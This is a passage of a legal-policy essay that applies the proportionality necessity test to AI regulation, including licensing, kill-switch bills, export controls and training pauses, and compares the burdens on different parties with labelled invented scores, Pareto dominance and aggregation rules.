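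The administration's practice is not entirely clear. An executive order in June 2026 offered developers a voluntary 30-day review of their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Later that month, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had effectively banned that model two weeks earlier.

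In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers.

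No statute names a party in this arrangement, but it burdened at least two. Anthropic lost about two weeks. Everyone outside the small groups of trusted partners went without both models for longer, including companies that had broken no rule and had no application to make. Foreign customers may have been worse off. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and those governments can't find out without a published text.

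Two weeks is also short for a licensing decision. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years for drug applications at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1986 and 1992. They use this figure to question whether the FDA's approach would suit the most advanced AI models, and don't predict that AI licensing would take as long. A delay that long would outlast the commercial life of most models, so licensing AI models on that timetable would come close to a ban.

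#### Smaller developers

How much work a licence application takes depends on what the authority requires. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework in 2023, which Guha and colleagues summarise. Applicants would have to supply information about their models, submit to audits, and run programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting.

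A measure adds less burden to a company that already does most of what it requires, as a company with a legal department may. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If they do, a licence that requires outside verification will add less to their costs than to those of a company that has not arranged for auditors.

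Guha and colleagues ask whether licensing would be anticompetitive and strengthen incumbents. Its fixed costs suggest that it would, but a legislature can reduce the effect by exempting smaller companies. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences only from platforms above set levels of monthly users and annual sales. Such a threshold exempts new companies until they grow past it. It also lets small developers release dangerous models without a licence, so the exemption may make licensing less effective.

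Updates create a second burden. Developers often change their models to fix faults or keep up with new conditions, and a licensing authority has to decide which changes require a new application. The FDA has explored plans that let the maker of a medical AI device agree on some updates in advance, but those plans would not cover a change in the setting or the patient population. Guha and colleagues point out that a system trained in one setting may perform worse in another, so strict relicensing could discourage the changes that would make it work there. A rural clinic would bear that burden if a supplier decided that adapting a licensed model to the clinic's patients was not worth a second application.

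Most of open-source researchers' work is adapting models. If each substantial change needed a licence, a graduate student who retrained a model for a new language might need one. If only the original developer needed a licence, the student would not, but people would be using a version of the model that the authority had not approved. The volunteers in the opening example, who feared having to hire a lawyer, would have reason to worry only under the first rule.

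#### Published weights

Open-weight developers face a harder problem when the law also requires them to monitor or withdraw a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

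A company that hosts its own model can comply with a measure that requires it to keep records, cut off a customer or stop answering requests, because every request passes through its computers. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control, since people download the model and run it on their own machines, and their requests never reach the developer. Their copies keep working even if the developer deletes its own, and some people will have modified the model and republished it under another name. The developer can ask them to stop, but it may not know who they are.

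A law that requires developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model effectively bans them from publishing its weights, even if the word "weights" does not appear in it. Developers could comply by offering the model only as a hosted service, which might even be more profitable. But a hosted service would not be a substitute for researchers who need the weights to study how the model works.

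A legislature can narrow a shutdown duty so that open-weight developers can comply with it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but the final text limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. An open-weight developer could have complied even though copies on other people's computers would have kept running. If the aim is to stop a dangerous model wherever it runs, the narrower duty is less restrictive but also less effective, so it does not qualify as an alternative under the necessity test.

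### Deployment restrictions

Several proposals would let the government block unsafe models, including a Senate draft that would have applied only to models with the most advanced capabilities. According to Stan, the draft would also have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would have let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Senators had not published a text when their talks stalled.

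House members have gone further. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which had become a discussion draft by early December. The bill would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, though it sets no binding federal safety standards.

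None of the proposed emergency AI powers is law yet. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, criticizes the proposals for not making clear what evidence would justify a shutdown. Even if the government never issues a shutdown order, the possibility of one may lead a developer to delay a launch or a customer to decide against building on a model.

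When the government uses its power to block or shut down a model, the timing determines who loses most. If it blocks a model before release, the developer loses expected revenue, and users go without a product they never had. If it shuts down a model already in use, a hospital's appointment system may stop working. The developer has other products and can go to court, while the hospital has to find a new supplier that week. The drafts that let a company challenge an order may not let its customers do so.

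Officials might treat open-weight releases more strictly than hosted ones. An official who wrongly allows a hosted model can later order it shut down, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious official would therefore block published weights on weaker evidence, which would burden researchers even though they did not cause that caution.

The SAFE AI Act would place two burdens on developers that an ordinary power to block does not. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hosted services could pass part of that liability on to users through higher prices, because the liability grows with use. A developer that gives its weights away can't do this, so it would have a strong reason to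 stop releasing them if the final text made it liable for what other people's copies of the model do.

State law also affects these burdens. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to spare developers from having to follow different rules in each state, and the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. For a large developer, that relief might have outweighed the new federal duties. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a developer could have to comply with both federal and California law.

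### Chip export controls

Some measures are designed to restrict foreign actors. American export controls on advanced chips limit what companies may sell abroad, and newer rules limit access to some advanced computing located outside China. These controls resemble a deployment restriction on hardware because they limit who may use it. The export rules formally bind the exporter, but the government imposes them to burden the foreign developer who would buy the chips.

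EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI* (2026) gives figures for that burden. The Chinese company Z.AI had been expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but may not do so until 2027. The gap between releases at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, could grow from six months to twelve or more.

These are forecasts, and the export rules may not be the only cause. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also cites steps by OpenAI and Anthropic to make it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers, a technique known as distillation. Private companies made that decision, and no court would count its effects as a burden of the export rules.

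American chip companies lose sales, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gain what EconoTimes describes as more time to keep professional customers. For these three developers, the measure is closer to a subsidy than a restriction. The measure also does not impose all of its intended burden. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

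The controls may also burden American researchers, although no export rule mentions them. Z.AI and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models. If their next models come out six months late, university laboratories in Ohio and Shanghai will both wait six months longer for the weights. American users will also have one fewer competitor to switch to, which lowers d in the formula above and makes it easier for domestic developers to pass on their own costs.

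### Pauses

Besides pausing development, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A developer that hoped to build it would therefore face both a temporary prohibition and a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent tests before most dangerous systems are used or deployed, and would also ban the worst outright.

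On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The *Claims Journal* reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. An injunction normally binds only the defendants and those acting with them. If the nonprofits won, the five companies would have to stop while a sixth with the same plans could carry on, whereas a statute could stop all six. The injunction would burden the defendants more than a statutory pause of the same length, because they would lose customers to the sixth company as well as time.

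A legislature could also slow development without stopping it. The draft SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities or what goes into building them. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the computation in a training run would restrict only the few companies that can afford the largest runs. Developers just below the limit would gain because their biggest competitors could no longer widen their lead.

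The volunteers in the opening example are right that a pause would place no legal duty on them. But the models they adapt come from companies that train large ones, so a pause would stop their supply of new weights. A volunteer who studies how existing models work would still have years of material, but one who maintains a free alternative to the latest commercial models would soon have nothing new to offer.

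During a year's pause in training, users would keep the models they already have, and might even get them more cheaply for a while because developers could use the idle training computers to serve customers. They would lose the improvements that the next models would have brought, and nobody can reliably estimate the value of those. A clinic content with its present software would hardly notice the loss, but it could matter a great deal to a patient waiting for a treatment that a better model might have helped to find.

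A pause in the United States alone would affect foreign developers in nearly the opposite way from an export control. Unless other governments joined the pause, foreign developers could keep training models while their American competitors could not. Foreign users of American models would miss the same improvements as American users, but they could not vote for or against the lawmakers who passed the pause.

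### The burdens side by side

The table describes these burdens without numbers. "Documented" marks a duty in a law or proposal, or an effect that someone has reported or forecast. "Inferred" marks a likely consequence of how the measure works. The developers' column has the most documented entries, partly because laws name developers and the press reports delayed launches. A court that considered only documented burdens would therefore underestimate the burdens on other parties.

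| Measure | Developers | Open-source researchers | Users | Foreign actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Must list high-risk systems before sale (documented) | Same duty if they supply a high-risk system (documented); harder independent testing (documented as a warning) | Public authorities must register too (documented) | Same duty, plus a representative in the EU (documented) |
| Notification | Two weeks to notify the EU; 24 hours to fifteen days to report incidents in California (documented) | Less paperwork below the EU threshold (documented); some weights withheld (inferred) | Reports may describe their activity (inferred) | EU duties apply to them, plus a representative (documented) |
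| Licensing | Approval before release; two weeks lost under informal federal review (documented); heavier for small companies (inferred) | Fewer published weights; possible licences for adapted models (inferred) | Only trusted partners had access in June 2026 (documented) | Late or no access to American models (inferred) |
| Deployment restriction | Blocked releases and emergency halts, if Congress passes the bills (documented) | Stricter treatment of published weights (inferred) | Sudden loss of a model they rely on (inferred) | Loss of blocked American models (inferred) |
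| Chip export controls | More time for American developers to keep customers (documented); lost sales for chip makers (inferred) | Later access to Chinese weights (inferred) | Less competition among suppliers (inferred) | Releases delayed by months (documented as a forecast) |
| Pause | No frontier training until the pause ends (documented) | No new weights to adapt (inferred) | Existing models stay, improvements stop (inferred) | Foreign developers catch up; foreign users miss improvements (inferred) |

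## When no measure is least restrictive for everyone

Even if a court could put an exact number on every burden in the table above, it might still find no least restrictive measure. If licensing is least restrictive for users and a pause is least restrictive for researchers, better evidence about their losses won't produce a single ranking, because the two groups' interests conflict.

### Burden profiles and dominance

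A measure's *burden profile* lists the burden it places on each party. Measure M *dominates* measure N if M burdens no party more than N does and burdens at least one party less. A measure is *undominated* if no available alternative dominates it.

The profiles below are invented but loosely follow the burdens already described. Scores run from 0 (no burden) to 10.

| Measure | Developers | Open-source researchers | Users | Foreign actors |
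|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Notification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Licensing | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment restriction | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Pause on the largest runs | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Notification dominates licensing, the deployment restriction and the pause. Notification and the pause burden foreign actors equally, but everyone else does better under notification. Registration dominates licensing and the deployment restriction but not the pause, because researchers and foreign actors would each lose one more point under registration than under the pause. Neither registration nor notification dominates the other, because developers prefer registration and researchers prefer notification. In total, dominance ranks five of the ten pairs.

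If all five measures achieved the aim equally well, a court could reject licensing, the deployment restriction and the pause without deciding whether developers matter more than users. But under registration and notification, the government only learns that a model exists. If the aim is to keep untested models away from the public, those two measures probably aren't effective enough. Suppose that only the other three are, and equally so. None of them dominates another, because the deployment restriction is mildest for developers, licensing is mildest for users, and the pause is mildest for researchers and foreign actors.

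The numbers are made up, but the difficulty is probably common. Registration and notification dominate other measures largely because they require so little, which is also why they may fail to achieve the aim. Once a court has discarded the ineffective options, the remaining measures are all strong enough to hurt somebody and may differ mainly in whom they hurt.

Dominance depends only on the order of the numbers within each column, so a court never has to compare a developer's 6 with a user's 2. If the users' burdens were 0, 0, 1, 100 and 3 instead of 0, 0, 2, 7 and 5, every result above would stay the same. This avoids a problem that Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, finds in Robert Alexy's method of balancing. Alexy gives light, moderate and serious interferences the values 1, 2 and 4, then multiplies and divides them. Petersen objects that such grades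 show only which interference is worse, so the values 1, 10 and 15 would be just as defensible and could change the outcome. The same objection would apply to adding up a row of the table.

The ranking depends on how finely a court divides the parties. Notification dominates the pause only because both score 1 for foreign actors, and those scores could be averages. Notification might score 2 for foreign developers and 0 for foreign users. A pause in one country might score 0 for foreign developers, because they can keep training, and 2 for foreign users. If foreign developers had their own column, notification would no longer dominate the pause. Dividing the parties further can remove dominance in this way, but it can't make a measure dominate its rival if the measure already burdens some party more than the rival does.

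### Alexy and Pareto optimality

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A situation is *Pareto optimal* if no such improvement is possible. The term also applies to problems with several objectives. *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) defines a solution as Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are to keep each party's burden low, the Pareto-optimal measures are exactly the undominated ones.

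In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy (2014) describes the necessity test as "a case of Pareto-optimality". He thinks of constitutional rights as principles that the law should realise as far as possible, alongside other principles that conflict with them. Suppose a law promotes consumer protection by interfering with the freedom to run a business. If a second law would protect consumers equally well and interfere less, replacing the first with it would benefit businesses without making consumers worse off. Anyone who wants to realise both principles as far as possible has to prefer the second law.

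He reads the suitability step in the same way. A German law required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting exam. In 1980 the Constitutional Court held that the exam did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry. Scrapping it would therefore help falconers without hindering the law's aim.

In these cases Alexy compares an aim with a right, and the right belongs to one group. If two measures are equally effective, only their interference with that right is left to compare. A court that can measure this interference can rank any two such measures or find them tied. With four groups, there are four interferences to compare, and a Pareto comparison gives only a partial ordering, because it ranks two measures only if no group's ranking contradicts another's.

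Alexy acknowledges in a footnote that the necessity test presupposes that replacing the harsher means with the milder one makes no difference to any other principle or goal. If the milder means would harm a third principle, the court can't decide the case by Pareto optimality and has to balance. Replacing the pause in the table with licensing would relieve developers and users but burden researchers and foreign actors, so by Alexy's account it requires balancing.

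The footnote may cover more cases than the main text. Borowski (2025), in *La ponderación de los medios alternativos*, also describes necessity as Pareto optimality, and observes that the classic test concerns one right, one restriction and the person who suffers it. He thinks alternatives that affect someone else are very common in practice, yet German constitutional scholars have mostly ignored them. Alexy's claim works well for falconers but is less useful for AI measures, because replacing one effective measure with another almost always makes somebody worse off.

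### Optimal and maximal measures

Economists have terms for choosing from a partial ordering, in which some options may not be ranked against each other. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. He takes the distinction from Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians. Every optimal option is maximal, but if two options are not ranked against each other, neither is optimal, though both can be maximal.

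In the necessity test's terms, an optimal measure is *the least restrictive measure*, and a maximal one is *a measure with no less restrictive alternative*. If a court ranks the three effective measures by dominance, then licensing, the deployment restriction and the pause are all maximal, and none is optimal. The same is true of registration and notification if all five measures are effective enough.

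Legal writers often use "less restrictive" and "least restrictive" interchangeably. Barak calls the test the requirement of "the less restrictive means", but says the legislator must choose the means that would "least limit" the right. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* says that a measure must have the least restrictive effect, and takes this to mean that no equally effective alternative infringes the individual's rights less. Treating the phrases as equivalent causes no problem when a court can rank every pair of measures by restrictiveness, as it usually can if only one person's right is at stake.

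When some pairs of measures are unranked, a legislature can always choose a maximal measure from a finite list, meaning one that no other measure dominates, but the list may not contain an optimal one. A search for a maximal measure can start anywhere on the list and move to another measure whenever that one dominates the current one. Each move lowers at least one burden and raises none, so the search never returns to an earlier measure and must stop at one that nothing dominates. In the example, no measure is optimal, so a court that insisted on one would leave the legislature no lawful way to achieve a legitimate aim. This is a good reason to require only a maximal measure when several parties bear the burdens.

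Sen argues that a choice can be fully reasoned even if no option is best. Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks, is usually said to have been indifferent between them. Sen prefers to think that it couldn't tell which was better and held out for the best, even though either was plainly better than starving. Similarly, he says Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could both insist on abolishing slavery even though, he imagines, Smith would have left more room for markets in the society that came after. The partial ranking they shared was enough for that decision. In the same way, all four parties in the example can accept that notification is milder than licensing without agreeing on anything else about licensing.

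Sen also distinguishes incompleteness that remains after all the reasoning is done from incompleteness that more information or reflection might remove. Legislators will meet both kinds. They may not know how long licensing delays will last, and finding out could allow them to rank a pair of measures they couldn't rank before. But the disagreement in the table doesn't come from missing information, since the numbers are stipulated. Legislators may also have to act before they have a complete ranking. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the phrase "decisional inescapability" to describe how people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. A legislature that waits for a complete ranking while a developer prepares to release an untested model has, in effect, chosen to allow the release.

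The maximal standard is too permissive. Suppose there were a fourth effective measure, a government testing service with the profile (0, 3, 5, 1). Compared with the pause, it would remove all ten points of developers' burden and add one point to researchers' burden. Few people would hesitate to call it less restrictive, but the pause would remain undominated because of that one point. A court that used only dominance would uphold the pause at the necessity step and leave the developers' complaint to the balancing step. Adding or weighting the burdens would solve this problem, but it would give up the advantage of never comparing one party's losses with another's.

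### How fast agreement disappears

Suppose k parties each rank n measures from mildest to harshest, without ties. Assume also that every order is equally likely and that no party's ranking depends on another's. *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981) uses the same assumptions for players who bargain over a list of possible outcomes.

Each of the other k − 1 parties has a 1 in n chance of ranking the same measure as least restrictive as the first party does. The probability that one measure is the least restrictive for everybody is therefore (1/n)^(k−1), or n^(1−k).

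| | Two parties | Three parties | Four parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Three measures | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 |
| Five measures | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/125 |

If four parties rank three measures independently and at random, the probability that one measure is least restrictive for all of them is 1/27, or just under 4 per cent. If a court only has to compare two particular measures, the probability that all four parties agree on which is less restrictive is 1/8.

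The number of undominated measures shows how much work dominance can do even when the parties don't all have the same favourite. With two parties and n measures, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, a sum that *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* gives for the equivalent problem of random points in a square. For three measures it comes to about 1.83. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1998), in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a set of Vectors*, derive a recurrence for any number of rankings. If E(n, k) is the expected number of undominated measures, it can be written as

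E(n, k) = E(n − 1, k) + E(n, k − 1)/n,

where E(1, k) = E(n, 1) = 1. With four parties, an average of 2.66 measures out of three are undominated. The probability that none of the three dominates another is about 70 per cent, so the deadlock in the invented example is what chance alone would usually produce.

Drafting more options helps to show that a particular measure is unnecessary, but makes it less likely that any of them is the least restrictive for everyone. If officials drafted 100 variants and the four parties ranked them independently, about 28 would be undominated on average, and the court could discard the other 72. The chance that one variant would be every party's favourite would be one in a million.

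Real rankings aren't independent, which can make a common favourite more or less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that all four parties share one ranking and an even chance that they rank independently. With three measures, the probability of a common favourite rises from 1/27 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/27 = 14/27. Agreement between only two parties raises the probability less. If researchers and foreign actors always had the same ranking, the four parties would count as three, and the probability would be 1/9.

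If two parties rank the measures in exactly opposite orders, no measure can be the least restrictive for everyone, even if all the other parties agree. A pause in one country comes close to creating this conflict, because foreign developers benefit from the time that domestic developers lose.

Parties are likely to agree on a ranking when measures differ only in amount. Almost everyone who has to wait for a licence would prefer a thirty-day review to a ninety-day one, although an applicant's competitors might not. Parties are less likely to agree on how to rank a licence against a pause, because the two restrict different activities. The effectiveness requirement probably makes agreement even rarer, because it excludes the light measures that most parties would rank near the top. In the example, removing registration and notification also removes all five dominance relations. The figure of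 1/27 is therefore not a forecast for AI legislation, but there is no reason to assume that the true probability is always higher.

### Redesigning a measure

A legislature can sometimes create a ranking by changing one of the measures. If it exempts open-source research from licensing, both at home and abroad, the burden on researchers falls from 8 to 2. The burden on foreign actors falls from 4 to 1, assuming many of them work with open-weight models.

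| Measure | Developers | Open-source researchers | Users | Foreign actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with the exemption | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pause on the largest runs | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Deployment restriction | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The new licence dominates the pause, because researchers and foreign actors bear the same burden under both while developers and users bear less. If the new licence is equally effective, the pause fails the necessity test. The original licence fails too, because it burdens researchers and foreign actors for no additional benefit. The new licence still doesn't dominate the deployment restriction, under which developers bear a burden of only 3.

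The new licence's dominance over the pause depends on two exact ties, and courts seldom hold legislatures to exact figures. Borowski illustrates this with a nine-level scale on which a legislature may depart from the court's assessment by one level in either direction. Small differences between measures then tend to disappear. With a margin of one point in the example, a government could maintain that the burden on researchers is 3 under the new licence and 1 under the pause, so the licence would no longer dominate. Three of the original five dominance relations would still hold: notification over licensing, and registration over both licensing and the deployment restriction.

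#### Exemptions and effectiveness

A more serious objection is that the exemption might make licensing less effective. A developer that expected its model to fail the tests could publish the weights and call the release research. If the aim is to keep untested models away from the public, such a release would be worse than an ordinary breach, because nobody can recall the copies.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how an exemption can change a developer's behaviour. In the paper's game, a developer chooses how open to make a general-purpose model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public and free to use). A second company then decides how much to invest in adapting the model. The regulator sets a threshold on the same scale, and only a developer below it pays a regulatory cost.

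The developer's best choice is always to withhold the model, release it fully, choose a level of openness that would have suited it anyway, or stop exactly at the threshold. In the last case, it may open its model just far enough to escape the regulatory cost. A developer already close to the threshold has the most to gain from this, because it gives up little control and avoids the whole cost.

Qiu and colleagues also find that, without regulation, developers of better-performing models generally prefer to keep them closed, since customers will pay for them without further improvement. That is mildly reassuring if the best models are also the most dangerous. But a licence is expensive, and the exemption becomes more attractive the harder it would be for a model to pass. The game is stylised, so a legislature can't use it to estimate how many developers would take the exemption, but it shows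 that an exemption's effect depends partly on people it wasn't meant for.

The legislature could write a narrower exemption, which might cover only work on models that have already passed the tests and require a new application for changes that add dangerous abilities. This could be as effective as the full licence, but it would relieve fewer people. If it lowered the burden on researchers only to 4 rather than 2, and on foreign actors only to 2 rather than 1, the profile would be (6, 4, 2, 2). The pause would again be milder for both groups, and neither measure would dominate the other. An exemption broad enough to restore the ranking may be too broad to count as equally effective.

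The exemption may still matter even if it slightly reduces effectiveness. Borowski quotes a 2022 decision in which the German Constitutional Court said that a measure may be disproportionate if a less restrictive one would be only slightly less effective. The court made this comparison at the balancing step. Borowski would prefer a separate step between necessity and balancing, because the court has to compare how much less the alternative restricts people with how much less it achieves. Under either approach, a court could find the pause disproportionate even if the exempted licence were slightly less effective, but not because of dominance alone.

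#### Compensation and fee relief

Financial support can lower a burden without exempting anyone from the tests. Suppose most of the researchers' 8 points come from application fees, legal advice and the cost of testing. The government could waive the fees and pay for the rest, while every model still went through the same examination. The licensing authority would lose no information or powers. Effectiveness could still suffer if waiving the fees led to more applications than officials could handle, but a larger budget for the authority would deal with that.

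The payments have to reach everyone whose burden prevents the ranking. If they reduced domestic researchers' burden to 2 but excluded foreign actors, licensing would have the profile (6, 2, 2, 4), and foreign actors would still prefer the pause. If foreign applicants received the same help, the profile could become (6, 2, 2, 1), as it did with the exemption.

If taxpayers provide the money, they become a fifth party with a burden of perhaps 1, and licensing no longer dominates a pause that costs them nothing. Borowski treats state finances as a separate constitutional interest, because the state raises the money through taxes and parliament controls the budget. Alexy's footnote excludes a third interest of this kind from a Pareto comparison.

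The developers could pay instead. Their burden is 6 under licensing and 10 under the pause, so a levy that added 2 points would still leave them better off than under the pause. The profile would be (8, 2, 2, 1), and licensing would dominate the pause at no cost to taxpayers. This requires only that a levy the developers would prefer to the pause raises enough to compensate the others, not that a point of burden is worth the same to a developer as to a researcher.

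This works only if the levy is actually paid. Borowski discusses a proposal by the German scholar Rainer Dechsling that it would be enough if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never did. But a researcher who receives nothing still bears all 8 points, so hypothetical compensation does not create dominance. It is one way of weighing some people's burdens against other people's.

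Payments also offset some burdens better than others. They can cover a lawyer's bill, but a doctoral student who waits a year for permission may miss the chance to finish a project, and no sum may make up for that. If only 3 of the researchers' 8 points came from expenses, paying those expenses would leave them at 5, and the pause would still be milder for them.

A government defending a pause could use the same methods. If it paid developers for their idle computers and so reduced their burden from 10 to 5, the pause's profile would be (5, 2, 5, 1). The exempted licence at (6, 2, 2, 1) would then no longer dominate the pause, because developers would prefer the pause. A court that compares a carefully redesigned licence with the crudest version of a pause may therefore reach a ranking that no longer holds once the government redesigns the pause too.

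## Rules for combining burdens across parties

Even after redesign, a court may face several measures that it cannot rank by dominance. It can rank them only by comparing one party's burdens with another's. A combining rule does this by giving each burden profile a single position in a ranking.

The table applies four such rules to the three equally effective measures from the original example. The bracketed numbers are the burdens on developers, open-source researchers, users and foreign actors, in that order.

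| Rule | Licensing (6, 8, 2, 4) | Deployment restriction (3, 5, 7, 6) | Pause (10, 2, 5, 1) | Least restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total burden | 20 | 21 | 18 | Pause |
| Total, counting users five times | 28 | 49 | 38 | Licensing |
| Burden on the worst-hit party | 8 | 7 | 10 | Deployment restriction |
| Total of the squared burdens | 120 | 119 | 130 | Deployment restriction |

Each measure is the least restrictive under at least one rule, so a government that chose the rule after seeing the results could defend whichever measure it had already picked.

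### Adding the burdens up

The most familiar method, which cost-benefit analysts rely on, is to add the burdens, counting each point the same whoever bears it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected would want the best average result. In the example, that person would choose the pause, because its average burden is 4.5 points, compared with 5 under licensing and 5.25 under the deployment restriction.

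The argument assumes that a point represents the same loss for every party. If users' points counted double, licensing would have the lowest total, at 22, compared with 23 for the pause and 28 for the deployment restriction. If developers' points counted one and a half times, the deployment restriction would be lowest, at 22.5, compared with 23 for each of the others. A court could trust the original result only if it knew the relative size of these points to well within a factor of two, and nobody measures burdens that precisely.

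Converting all burdens into money gives the court a common unit but doesn't solve the problem of comparing them across parties. A developer might pay €1 million to avoid a month's delay, while a doctoral student might be able to pay only €1,000 to avoid losing a year's work. By that measure, the developer's burden counts as a thousand times larger, mainly because the developer is richer.

A deeper objection, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that adding up gains and losses treats a society like one person, who can sensibly accept pain today for a benefit tomorrow. Developers who lose ten points under the pause gain nothing from the points researchers save. Defenders of adding can reply that a legislature passes many laws, and that if each one keeps the total burden low, most people will be better off over the years. That reply is fair for traffic rules but less convincing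 for AI, because a series of measures aimed at published weights would burden the same researchers every time.

Adding burdens also requires deciding how to account for the number of people in each party. If a user score of 2 is the average user's loss, the total should include that loss once for each user. The factor of five in the table is invented and far too low, since a few companies train frontier models and a very large number of people use them. If each user point counts w times, the totals are 18 + 2w for licensing, 14 + 7w for the deployment restriction and 13 + 5w for the pause. Licensing has the lowest total once w exceeds 5/3. At w = 1,000, the developers' ten points make up only 0.2 per cent of the pause's total, and the combined ranking is the same as the users' own.

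### The worst-hit and the worst-off

A court could instead compare only the largest burden that each measure places on any party. The rationale is that if the party with the most to complain about can accept a measure, the others can too. Rawls similarly argued that people who didn't know what place they would occupy in society would choose the arrangement that was best for whoever was worst off. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to a single statute goes beyond his theory.

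His argument also concerns the party that ends up worst off, which may not be the party the measure burdens most. Suppose developers start with 20 points of well-being, researchers with 10, and users and foreign actors with 12 each.

| What each party has left | Developers | Open-source researchers | Users | Foreign actors | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 14 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Deployment restriction | 17 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
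| Pause | 10 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 7 |

The pause ranked last when the court looked at the worst-hit party, but it ranks first when the court looks at what each party has left, because developers can lose ten points and still have more than most. Rawls's reasoning favours looking at what is left. A rights court would probably be more comfortable looking at the loss, since it normally asks what the state took from someone and not how much that person still has. For example, a newspaper's right to publish doesn't depend on its wealth.

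Either version can favor a measure that slightly reduces one party's burden but greatly increases the burdens on others. For example, a fourth measure that burdened every party by 7 points would count as less restrictive than licensing because its largest burden would be lower. Yet compared with licensing, it would reduce researchers' burden by only one point while increasing developers' by one, users' by five and foreign actors' by three.

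A compromise is to give large burdens extra weight without ignoring small ones, for example by squaring the scores. Going from 9 to 10 then adds 19 to the total, while going from 1 to 2 adds 3. The measure that burdens everyone by 7 scores 196 and drops to last place. But the choice of squaring is arbitrary. If the court raised the burdens to the power of 1.5 instead, the pause would be first again, with about 46.6 against 48.2 for licensing and 49.6 for the deployment restriction. The outcome of the case would therefore depend on how much extra weight the court decided a heavy burden deserves.

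### The strongest individual complaint

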